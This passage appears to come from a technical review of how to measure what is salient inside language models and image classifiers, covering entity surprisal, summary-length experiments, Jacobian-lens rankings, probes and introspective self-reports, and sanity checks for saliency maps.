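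The negative coefficient reverses the raw result and contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that salient entities have higher surprisal even after these controls. The direction may have changed because of length. Writers often refer to a central entity by a short name or a pronoun, and short mentions tend to have higher average surprisal. In an example from Lin and Zeldes, "People" has a surprisal of 8.12, while "The tips of the noses of the aardvarks" averages only 5.23 because it contains many predictable words, such as "the" and "of".

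Removing salience from the equation also worsened the fit far less than removing the mention's length or nesting. An entity's own surprisal is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will appear in a summary.

Lin and Zeldes found a stronger relationship when they measured how an entity affects the surprisal of other text. They put an entity in front of each sentence in its document, such as "Discrimination:" or "Psychologists:" before a sentence about discrimination in America. To make the prompts comparable, one version used only the main noun of each mention. The sentences' average surprisal was 0.47 standard deviations below the document's average after entities with a salience of 5, and 0.04 above it after entities with a salience of 0. The difference was not significant for conversations or video blogs, which change topic often.

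This suggests that an entity's salience could also be measured by how much easier it makes the rest of the text to predict. However, much of the effect could come from repetition, which lowers surprisal. The example sentence itself contains the word "discrimination". Central entities probably appear in more sentences, so repetition would lower surprisal more often for them. Excluding every sentence that mentions the entity would show how much of the effect remains.

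### What survives as summaries shorten

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) inferred models' salience rankings from the summaries the models wrote. They asked models to summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model with less space drops the least important information first. Their measure is behavioural and uses no activations, gradients or attention weights.

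To track what survived, they used questions that suit a whole type of document, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" GPT-4o proposed the questions, and the researchers merged duplicates. A smaller model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. Another program checked which of these claims each summary supported:

answerability = claims supported by the summary / all claims in the answer

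If an answer contains six claims and a summary supports three of them, the answerability is 0.5. Averaging over documents gives a score for each question at each length.

The researchers tested 13 models on 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. For clinical trials, even 10-word summaries tended to cover the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. A topic's frequency across the abstracts did not determine its rank. Only 26 per cent of the abstracts discussed adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts consistently included this information.

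When a model summarised the same documents five times, the average correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.98. But summaries made of randomly selected text had a consistency of 0.92. Averaging over many documents removes most of the randomness, and information that takes up more of a document is more likely to be selected at random. Most of the stability could therefore come from the documents and the averaging, without any strong preference in the model. At the level of individual claims, which is a stricter test, agreement between runs of the same model was about 0.75 to 0.80.

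Eighteen experts rated the questions from 1 (least important) to 5 (most important). Three physicians rated the questions about clinical trials, and five people rated those for each of the other document types. The table gives average rank correlations. The columns for summaries and for GPT-4o's direct ratings show how well each agrees with the experts.

| Documents | Average words | Between experts | Model summaries | Random summaries | GPT-4o's ratings |
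|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 10,837 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Astrophysics | 703 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Related work | 459 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Clinical trials | 290 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The rankings from the models' summaries agreed with the experts' rankings at 0.24 on average, barely more than the 0.22 for random summaries. Disagreement between experts explains some of this low agreement, particularly in astrophysics, where different papers may need different kinds of summary. But the physicians agreed moderately well with one another, and the models' summaries still did no better than random ones on clinical trials.

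The length of the summaries may partly explain this. Trienes and colleagues used the 200-word summaries for this comparison because their scores matched the experts best. An average clinical abstract has only 290 words, so a 200-word summary leaves out less than a third of it, which reveals little about priorities. For meetings, 200 words is about 2 per cent of the transcript, and the models clearly beat the random baseline. The four models with individual meeting results scored between 0.51 and 0.59, close to the experts' agreement with one another. The reported average of 0.31 must include systems that did much worse.

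The overall average therefore understates how well some models matched people when they had to be selective. But only four types of document support this explanation, and each ranking contains 10 to 21 questions, so a gap as small as 0.25 versus 0.31 could easily be due to chance.

### Stability, stated rankings and internal measures

A measure can be highly consistent without agreeing with people. One that always gave the highest score to the longest word would be perfectly consistent but might be unrelated to what readers notice. Repeating the calculation is an even weaker test for internal measures than it was for the summaries, because a gradient or an attention weight normally comes out the same every time for the same network and input, so its consistency is 1 by construction. A better test would be to paraphrase the text and check whether the same ideas still rank highest.

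Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the questions directly, using instructions similar to the experts'. GPT-4o's ratings matched the experts' at 0.53, compared with 0.25 for the rankings from its summaries. These averages are not quite comparable because the researchers did not have GPT-4o summarize the meetings. On the other three document types, its ratings score 0.49 and its summaries score 0.24, the same as random summaries.

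A model's ratings and summaries can disagree about the same question. All three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the highest rating of 5. The models rated these results 4.0 when asked directly, but the score derived from their summaries was only 2.5 on the same scale. For the study's recommendations, the physicians' average was 2.0, the models' direct rating was 3.6 and the score from their summaries was 4.6. One physician explained that readers should decide on the implications for themselves. The scoring may exaggerate the difference for statistical results, since a summary could report the main finding and still omit many of the figures in the full answer.

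Noise in the ratings does not fully explain the gap between what models say and what they do. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the highest correlation to expect between them is:

√(r₁ × r₂)

For GPT-4o-mini, the direct ratings had a consistency of 0.73 and the summaries 0.98, which limits the correlation between them to about 0.85. The observed correlation was 0.56. Other models' ratings were much less stable, with a consistency of 0.20 for OLMo, a smaller open model.

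The better match between GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' could partly come from the format, since both rated importance on the same scale and neither had to fit information into a limited space. Trienes and colleagues note that the experts' ratings may not reflect how people actually write summaries. Asking experts to write summaries at the same five lengths would give a fairer comparison with the models' behaviour.

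Researchers who validate an internal measure therefore need to decide whether it should explain what the model selects or what it reports as important. The same distinction matters when they compare self-reports with internal probes. An attention score that predicted which facts GPT-4o keeps in its summaries could explain the model's behaviour well and still differ from the experts' judgements. A score that matched the experts but not the summaries would be a poor guide to what the model will leave out.

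## Checking which concepts are prominent inside a language model

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a language model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gradients and other input-level measures score only the words in the prompt, so they give "spider" no score. To measure how prominent the concept is, a researcher needs a direction for it, meaning a pattern of activations that grows stronger when the model is using the concept, and a rule for measuring how much that direction stands out.

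### Three definitions of prominence

Let h be the network's activations at one layer and position, and v a direction of length 1 that represents a concept. The simplest definition is the share of the activations that lies along that direction:

share = (v·h)² / ‖h‖²

Over many inputs, the equivalent is the share of the total variance that the direction explains.

A second definition of a concept's prominence is how strongly a detector for that concept responds. The detector may be a probe trained on labelled examples or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Detectors, like single neurons, differ in the usual range of their scores, so a researcher has to rescale the scores before ranking them.

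The third definition is the concept's effect on what the model is likely to output, either immediately or later in the text. Ranking concepts by this effect can reverse their ranking by share. Suppose h has a component of 10 along a direction that tracks line length and a component of 1 along the direction for "spider". Line length then accounts for about 99 per cent of the squared length of h. But if each unit of line length raises the score of a related word by 0.01, and each unit of "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 2, line length has an effect of 0.1 and "spider" has an effect of 2.

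### Probes that find the wrong concept

A probe trained without labels may find whatever feature is most prominent, even if the researcher wanted another one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They examined a method that Burns, Ye and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for finding what a model represents as true. For each question, the researcher writes one version answered "yes" and another answered "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises:

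loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. A probe that tracks truth can bring both terms to zero, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can also do this by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 for questions containing the word "banana", and 0 and 1 for all others. Its loss would be zero even though its outputs wouldn't depend on which answers were true.

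The proof does not show which property a real probe will find, so the researchers also ran experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to each film review, unsupervised probes often sorted the reviews by that word instead of by whether the review was positive. When the text included a character's opinion, the probes tended to sort by that opinion.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Their method groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, which removes much of the difference caused by a distracting feature. This helped probes find the intended property, but it does not separate what the model represents as true from what it represents as a character's belief. Researchers should therefore test a probe on examples where the intended concept and its likely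 rivals would give different answers before treating its score as a measure of that concept's prominence.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, turned the third definition into a ranking of every token in a model's vocabulary. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, works as follows:

1. **Measure effects.** Take the activations at one layer and position of a prompt. Calculate how a tiny change in each number would alter the final layer's activations at that position and at every later one. The resulting table of gradients is a Jacobian matrix.
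2. **Average.** Repeat this for many positions in 1,000 prompts and average the matrices. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. **Translate.** To read a new activation h, multiply it by J. The product estimates what h would contribute to the final layer in a typical context.
4. **Score the vocabulary.** Apply the model's own last step, which normalises the result and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to obtain a score for each token. Then sort the tokens.

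In one line:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

The averaging in the second step separates what the model could output about a concept from how it uses the concept in one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the last step directly to the intermediate activations. The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, but the J-lens gives readable results in earlier layers.

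Like any gradient, the J-lens is limited because it treats the rest of the network as if it were linear. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they only predict the next token. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the readings are useful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network.

### Effects on reports and reasoning

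To test whether highly ranked concepts affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They then replaced the component along the "Soccer" direction with an equally large one along "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In the web-spinning prompt, "spider" appeared at intermediate layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 legs to 6.

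Across 50 prompts that depended on an unstated intermediate concept, similar swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 70 per cent of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the answer "8".

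The next experiments are the most relevant to how prominence should be defined. Gurnee and colleagues derived directions for concepts without using the J-lens, for example by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They split each direction into a J-space part, which a few J-lens directions can reproduce, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts using only one of the two parts at a time.

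| | Naming a chosen item | Using an unstated concept |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part's share of variance | 6 to 7% | about 10 to 15% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success meant reaching the model's top five answers in the first experiment and its top answer in the second. The researchers gave every swap in the first experiment the same magnitude, so the J-space part's greater success was not due to a larger swap. The last row shows that most of the remainder's effect came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

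The first result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The second is more informative, since the intermediate concept never appears in the model's output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space patterns as "smaller in magnitude than other representations". Together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. A researcher who ranked concepts by size alone would therefore mostly be ranking the rest of the activity, much of which seems to be grammar and bookkeeping.

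A high rank in the lens does not show that the model is using the concept for its current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" ranked near the top of the lens whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

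The task also affects whether a concept appears in the lens. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same passage when the model was asked how long a line was. Like human gaze, this measure depends on the instructions, so a comparison with people has to give both the same instructions.

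Gurnee and colleagues also tested a graded score, the cosine similarity between the activations and a concept's J-lens direction. In 192 trials, they replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another, for example France with China in questions about the country's capital or language. The swap changed the top answer as intended in 76 trials, and it worked more reliably for concepts that scored higher before the swap. Countries scored highest and number words lowest. This is some evidence that differences in the score are meaningful, though number words may have scored low only because the lens represents them badly.

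### Objections from two neuroscientists

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of how the brain makes a small selection of its information available for speech, reasoning and control. Anthropic invited comments from two of the theory's developers, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) welcome the findings but list several differences between the J-space and the brain. For instance, the J-space has no dedicated neurons and lacks most of the recurrent activity that sustains information in the brain. Two of their other objections matter for ranking concepts.

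About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, whereas human working memory holds three or four items by most estimates. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the figure of 25 is too high because several tokens can describe one thing. Gurnee and colleagues later found evidence for this, counting one or two coherent ideas per layer and around six in total. If "orange", "lemon" and "fruit" are the top three entries in a ranking, a researcher should probably merge them before comparing the ranking with a human list.

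The original draft also did not demonstrate "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a model an image at increasing contrast and checking whether its concept abruptly appears in the J-space at some threshold contrast while earlier layers respond gradually. This is similar to the test with tilted bars, but it checks for a jump instead of a smooth rise.

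In a related experiment with text, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers the activations changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network they were close to those for one country or the other. If concepts become prominent abruptly like this, the order of those below the threshold may be little more than noise, so a measure of agreement with human judgements should give more weight to the highest-ranked concepts.

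### Checking a lens against free writing

Checking such a ranking externally requires a second measure of what is salient to the model. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) obtained one in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* by letting the model write freely. Their "entity lens" adapts the J-lens to people, places and other named things. It averages Jacobians over a few reference entities of the same type, each in the prompt "{} is known for", and applies the average to the entity of interest.

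For each entity, the model wrote 90 tokens after "{} is best known for" and another 90 after a prompt asking for facts. The researchers recorded how often a particular fact, such as a person's sport or a landmark's country, came up in either text. They compared this with how often the lens placed the same fact in its top five. The table shows 5 of the 14 kinds of fact.

| Fact | Mentioned in free writing | In the lens's top five |
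|---|---|---|
| City's country | 96% | 71% |
| Person's sport | 69% | 36% |
| Star's constellation | 48% | 6% |
| Country's capital | 29% | 42% |
| Person's father | 11% | 1% |

Across all 14 kinds of fact, the rank correlation was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.03. The check is not fully independent, because one of the writing prompts is almost identical to the prompt used to build the lens. The kinds of fact also overlap, since several concern the same countries or people. A correlation across kinds of fact also does not show that the lens correctly ranks the facts about any one person.

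Some of the misses are easy to explain. For a star named "rho01 Cnc", the lens returned "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also an abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. Most of the university names the model predicted began with the token "University", which does little to identify the specific university.

Rohweder and colleagues evaluated the lens against the model's own behaviour. A perfect correlation would show that the lens predicts what this model tends to mention, but people might associate quite different things with the same entity. The model's associations may well resemble people's because it learned from human writing, but the researchers did not test this.

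They did show that prominence depends on the comparison, as it does for a tilted bar. One version of their lens subtracts the reference entities:

plain lens = average of Jᵢ × s

contrastive lens = average of Jᵢ × (s − sᵢ)

Here s is the activation for the entity, and sᵢ and Jᵢ are the activation and Jacobian for reference entity i. For 61 French people, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 in the contrastive lens when none of the eight reference people were French, and 665 when all eight were. In the plain lens, the corresponding ranks were 64 and 55, so the choice of reference people made little difference.

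### Ranking concepts of more than one token

The J-lens ranks single tokens, so it cannot rank "black hole", which most tokenisers split in two. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a "Concept Lens" that ranks phrases and single tokens together. It takes high-ranking tokens from an existing lens and has the model complete each into a phrase, with the original prompt in view. To score a candidate phrase, it inserts the phrase into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember it, followed by an unrelated fact about Paris. The phrase's direction is the model's activations during the unrelated fact minus their usual values. The score is the similarity between that direction's effect on the final layer and the effect of the activation under study.

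This scoring also ignores vector length. The ordinary J-lens can rank a token with a long vector above one whose direction matches the activation better, so the two rules may rank even single tokens differently.

Gong and colleagues tested five models on 2,400 prompts that required an unstated intermediate phrase. For example, one prompt asked for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model should represent "black hole" before answering "event horizon". The J-lens ranked the unstated phrase in the top ten at some layer in 36.6 per cent of cases on average. The R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better, did so in 54.5 per cent, and an earlier method with a fixed list of phrases did so in 21.7 per cent.

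Most failures occurred because the phrase was never a candidate. When the researchers added it to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and lens. A concept's absence from such a ranking is therefore weak evidence that the concept is not prominent.

Swapping one phrase for another also changed the models' answers. In 16 to 59 per cent of trials, the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it, compared with less than 2 per cent for random directions. But Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking itself has no ground truth. They decided which concept each prompt should require, but a model might reach the answer without it.

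### Asking the model

Asking a model what is prominent inside it would be much easier, but Anthropic, writing about earlier experiments on Claude, calls its models' ability to introspect "still highly unreliable and limited in scope". *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) tested models' numerical self-reports against probes for four pairs of concepts, such as happy and sad or interested and bored.

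They generated 40 conversations of ten turns with a small Llama model. After each turn, they asked the model to rate a state such as how happy it was from 0 to 9, without showing it any earlier ratings. The most probable digit was almost the same every time, so they averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the rating is 7.4.

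The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 between these ratings and the matching probe. Strengthening a concept's direction in the activations also moved the rating as expected, so the ratings depended at least partly on the internal state.

A later revision is much less encouraging. Martorell and Bianchi read the probes both before the question and while the model was producing its rating. Asking the question changed the probe scores, and the ratings barely tracked the scores from before the question but tracked the later ones better. This closer match is hard to interpret, because the later scores come from the same computation that produces the rating and may partly encode the rating itself.

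The ratings were not specific to the concept either. In six of seven models, the average rating was more closely associated with the strongest of the other three probes than with the matching probe. This comparison is somewhat harsh, since the strongest of three noisy associations will often exceed a fourth that is equally good. But the models' ratings of their own state were also associated with their ratings of the user's state (0.27 to 0.38) almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). Ratings from larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no more specific to the matching probe.

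A model's self-report is therefore a poor substitute for an internal measure. Similarly, models' stated ratings of importance differed from what they kept in their summaries. A self-report is also a poor standard for validating an internal measure, unless the researcher has shown that it reflects the model's state before the question.

### A design for human rankings of concepts

These experiments check their results against a model's output, a probe or an answer that the researchers intended, but not against a human ranking of concepts. Before comparing an internal ranking with a human one, a researcher has to decide what people can sensibly judge. People can judge what a text brings to their own minds, and the internal measure to compare with their judgements depends on the question they are asked. They cannot see inside the model, so asking them what it is "thinking about" would collect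 their theories about language models.

| Question for people | Corresponding measure |
|---|---|
| Which of these two ideas does the passage bring to mind more strongly? | Lens scores at the end of the passage |
| Which idea do you need more in order to answer the question? | Change in the model's answer when the concept's direction is removed |
| What sets this country apart from the others listed? | Contrastive entity lens, with the same countries as references |

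The first question is the closest to salience. The passages should imply concepts without naming them, because otherwise people and models could agree just by repeating prominent words. One group of people would read each passage and write down the first few ideas that come to mind. The researcher would combine these with the top concepts from the lens and a few unrelated ones, merge near-synonyms, and fix the list before scoring anything. Taking candidates from the lens alone would exclude any concept that people notice but the lens misses.

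A second group would then choose between the two concepts in each pair. Eight concepts per passage make 28 pairs, so 100 passages with 20 people judging each pair would require 56,000 choices, or 280 people making 200 each.

The model should read the passage under the same general instruction as the people but should not see the list of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can make it almost as prominent in the lens as telling the model to think about it. The researcher should also choose the layers and positions in advance, and score the same candidates by variance and by probe strength to see which definition of prominence best matches human judgement.

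Some concepts may rank high in any text, just as people tend to look at the centre of any photograph. Researchers can measure this by scoring each passage's candidates with the model's activations from a different passage. The lens's rankings should match human judgements clearly better when the activations come from the right passage. They should also do better than a ranking by word frequency and a ranking by how often the model mentions each concept when it writes freely about the passage, since that last ranking requires no access to the model's internals.

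## Deciding what agreement or disagreement shows

Comparing a model-internal salience measure with human judgements tests both whether the measure captures what stands out to the model and whether the model resembles people. Suppose people rank a fishing rod first and a network's gradient map ranks a bird first. The network may really respond more to the bird, or it may rely on the rod while the map fails to show this. The disagreement alone does not show which is the case. *SPADE* (2023), a paper on debugging networks, similarly criticises a common check of saliency maps for confusing the behaviour of the model, which may rely on accidental patterns in its training data, with the behaviour of the method that produces the map.

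Agreement can also mislead, because the map and the human judgements may both reflect a simple feature of the image. Morcos and Leavitt point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also stand out to people. Such maps will therefore tend to look right whatever the network has learned.

### A worked example with probabilities

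This example uses invented numbers to show how much a comparison can prove. Before comparing the measure with human judgements, a researcher assigns a probability of 0.5 to the measure being valid and 0.6 to the model being human-like, and treats the two as independent.

| Situation | Probability beforehand | Chance of agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid measure, human-like model | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
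| Valid measure, model not human-like | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Invalid measure | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Even an invalid measure has a 0.3 chance of agreement, because edges or a central subject can produce it. The products add up to 0.43, the overall probability of agreement. If the rankings agree, the probability that the measure is valid rises to (0.24 + 0.04)/0.43 = 0.65. If they disagree, it falls to 0.39. Disagreement also lowers the probability that the model is human-like from 0.6 to 0.47, so it is weak evidence against both claims.

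Controls for edges, position and similar shortcuts make agreement much stronger evidence of validity. If they cut the 0.3 to 0.05, agreement raises the probability of validity to 0.92. Controls can also remove some genuine agreement, but this matters less. Even if they also lowered the 0.8 to 0.6 and the 0.2 to 0.1, the probability would still be 0.89.

Disagreement is more informative when other tests have already supported the measure. If those tests had raised the probability that the measure is valid to 0.9, disagreement would lower it only to 0.85, while the probability that the model is human-like would fall from 0.6 to 0.32. So it makes sense to test the measure on the model before comparing it with human judgements.

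### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and it can have either property without the other.

*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, provides faithful examples of both kinds, from two networks trained to read handwritten digits in images with a small coloured square in the corner. In one network's training images the square had a different colour for each digit, and in the other's the colours were random. When the researchers randomised the colours in the test images, the first network's accuracy fell from 99.6 to 46.1 per cent, so it must have relied heavily on the square. The other network's accuracy stayed at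 98.1 per cent.

To illustrate unfaithful explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model's answers by highlighting parts of the text at random. It highlights content words when the answer is correct and punctuation marks when the answer is wrong.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The map highlights the digit, and the network reads the digit | The system highlights content words chosen at random |
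| **Implausible** | The map highlights the coloured square, and the network relies on the square | The system highlights punctuation marks chosen at random |

People using the imagined system would get better at spotting wrong answers, because the explanations look worse when the model is wrong. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. The dangerous case is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

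Agreement with human salience judgements is at best evidence of plausibility. Even that depends on what people were asked, since clicking on what stands out doesn't show what they would expect a classifier to use.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A salience map might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions.

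### Deleting and inserting high-scoring items

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring items first and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. An insertion test starts with an empty input and restores the highest-scoring items first, so confidence should rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the confidence curve. Suppose a deletion test removes a picture's four patches one at a time, and the network's confidence starts at 0.9. One map's order lowers it to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.28. Another map's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of about 0.58. The first map did better because a smaller area means confidence fell faster. The masking experiments of Langlois and colleagues used the same idea, but with human maps determining which parts of the image the networks received.

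As with occlusion, the result depends on what replaces the deleted parts. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps from a vision transformer that classifies breast scans. They deleted patches by replacing them with extreme dark or bright values, by replacing them with each image's own minimum value, or by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using them. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better.

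| Order of deletion | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

A random order did about as well as any map with black patches, but every map clearly beat it with attention masking. HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, would look worthless with black patches and moderately good with attention masking. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which adds gradients to attention rollout, took the top two places with all four replacements, which is stronger evidence than a first place with one of them. The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking of maps may differ for a better model.

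Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability when they tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50. They also proved that it occurs in linear models, where the optimal methods include gradient times input if the test sets deleted inputs to zero, and the plain gradient if it adds random noise to them instead. For example, in the function 3a + b with a = 0.1 and b = 2, setting b to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting a to zero lowers it by only 0.3. But the same amount of noise moves the output three times as far when added to a as when added to b. Both results are correct, because setting an input to zero measures how much its current value contributes to the output, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to changes in that input.

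Replacement also produces pictures unlike any in the network's training data. A fall in confidence might mean either that the network lost important information or that it received a strange input. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed more information also made the pictures less natural. Using a program to fill the gap with a likely background did not solve the problem. For most replacements, the network still confidently assigned a class when the replacement filled the whole picture.

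Insertion rankings changed less from one replacement to another, but this doesn't show that insertion is the better test, because 80 per cent of the insertion score came from pictures far outside the normal range. A map can score well by quickly making the picture look normal again, whether or not it highlights what the network relied on in the original.

One alternative is to delete the high-scoring pixels from the training pictures too and retrain the network, so that the altered pictures are no longer unfamiliar to it. Poolpol and colleagues report that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several attribution methods performed close to a random ranking. However, retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use information that the original network ignored. The result is therefore better evidence of where the information was than of what the original network used.

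### Randomising weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In a separate test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised at least 95 per cent of the labels, then compared their maps with those from normally trained networks.

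Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights became random, as they should. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the signs of the scores. It stayed high when they ignored the signs, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps. Many comparisons with human data ignore the signs, so they may use the version of the measure that depends less on training.

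Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a method can fail because of the pictures chosen. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network's map and a trained network's map could both correctly highlight the digit. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The guided backpropagation maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. Guided backpropagation also passed a task in which each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label.

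The evidence is mainly a set of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation maps sometimes depend on training. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the maps barely change with the class, because training could change which objects the network responds to, and therefore the map, even if the map reveals little about which class an object supports.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also argue, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that the randomization test favours noisy maps, because it rewards maps for changing and noise changes reliably. They proved that uninformative random maps get close to the best possible score on a standard index of image similarity. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for part of their success on the test.

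The other problem is that a partly randomised network keeps much of its original behaviour. Binder and colleagues left the lower layers of a trained network intact and randomised the rest. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. In their examples, lakes and grass stayed irrelevant while faces and the outline of a fish stayed relevant. Some similarity between the maps is therefore a sign of faithfulness. This argument weakens as the randomisation reaches the lowest layers.

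The choice of similarity measure can also determine whether a map passes a test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a transformer's built-in map with the map from a fully randomised copy. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but their top tenths overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. If every score lies between 0.8 and 1.2, two unrelated maps have a similarity of about 0.99. Studies of rankings should use rank correlation or top-k overlap.

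*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, though these criticisms are a reason to be careful even with "necessary". The checks are still useful in comparisons with people, where untrained networks serve as a baseline.

### Planting a known cue

A planted cue comes closest to providing a correct answer. The researcher adds something to the training images that predicts the label, such as the coloured square, confirms that the network relies on it, and checks whether the map highlights it. In the experiment of Bang and colleagues, the pixel with the highest gradient lay in the square for 93.7 per cent of images when the network had been trained with colours that predicted the digit, and for none when it had been trained with random colours. The second result shows that the gradient was not highest in the square merely because a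 bright square stands out against a black background.

A network may ignore a cue that a researcher has planted, so it is important to confirm that the network relies on it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) measures this reliance with a score. The researchers start with an image that lacks the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the cue and record the probability that the model gives to that class. They call a model normal if the score stays below 0.1 for every class and cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varies the strength of the cue by putting a patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in the training data. As the share rose, the network recognised fewer ships that carried the patch and fewer dogs that lacked it. A valid measure should give the patch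 more weight as this reliance grows.

The score for a planted cue needs a sensible baseline. If the cue covers 1 per cent of the picture, a blank map labels 99 per cent of the pixels correctly. *SPADE* avoids this problem by using the AUC, on which a blank map would score 0.5.

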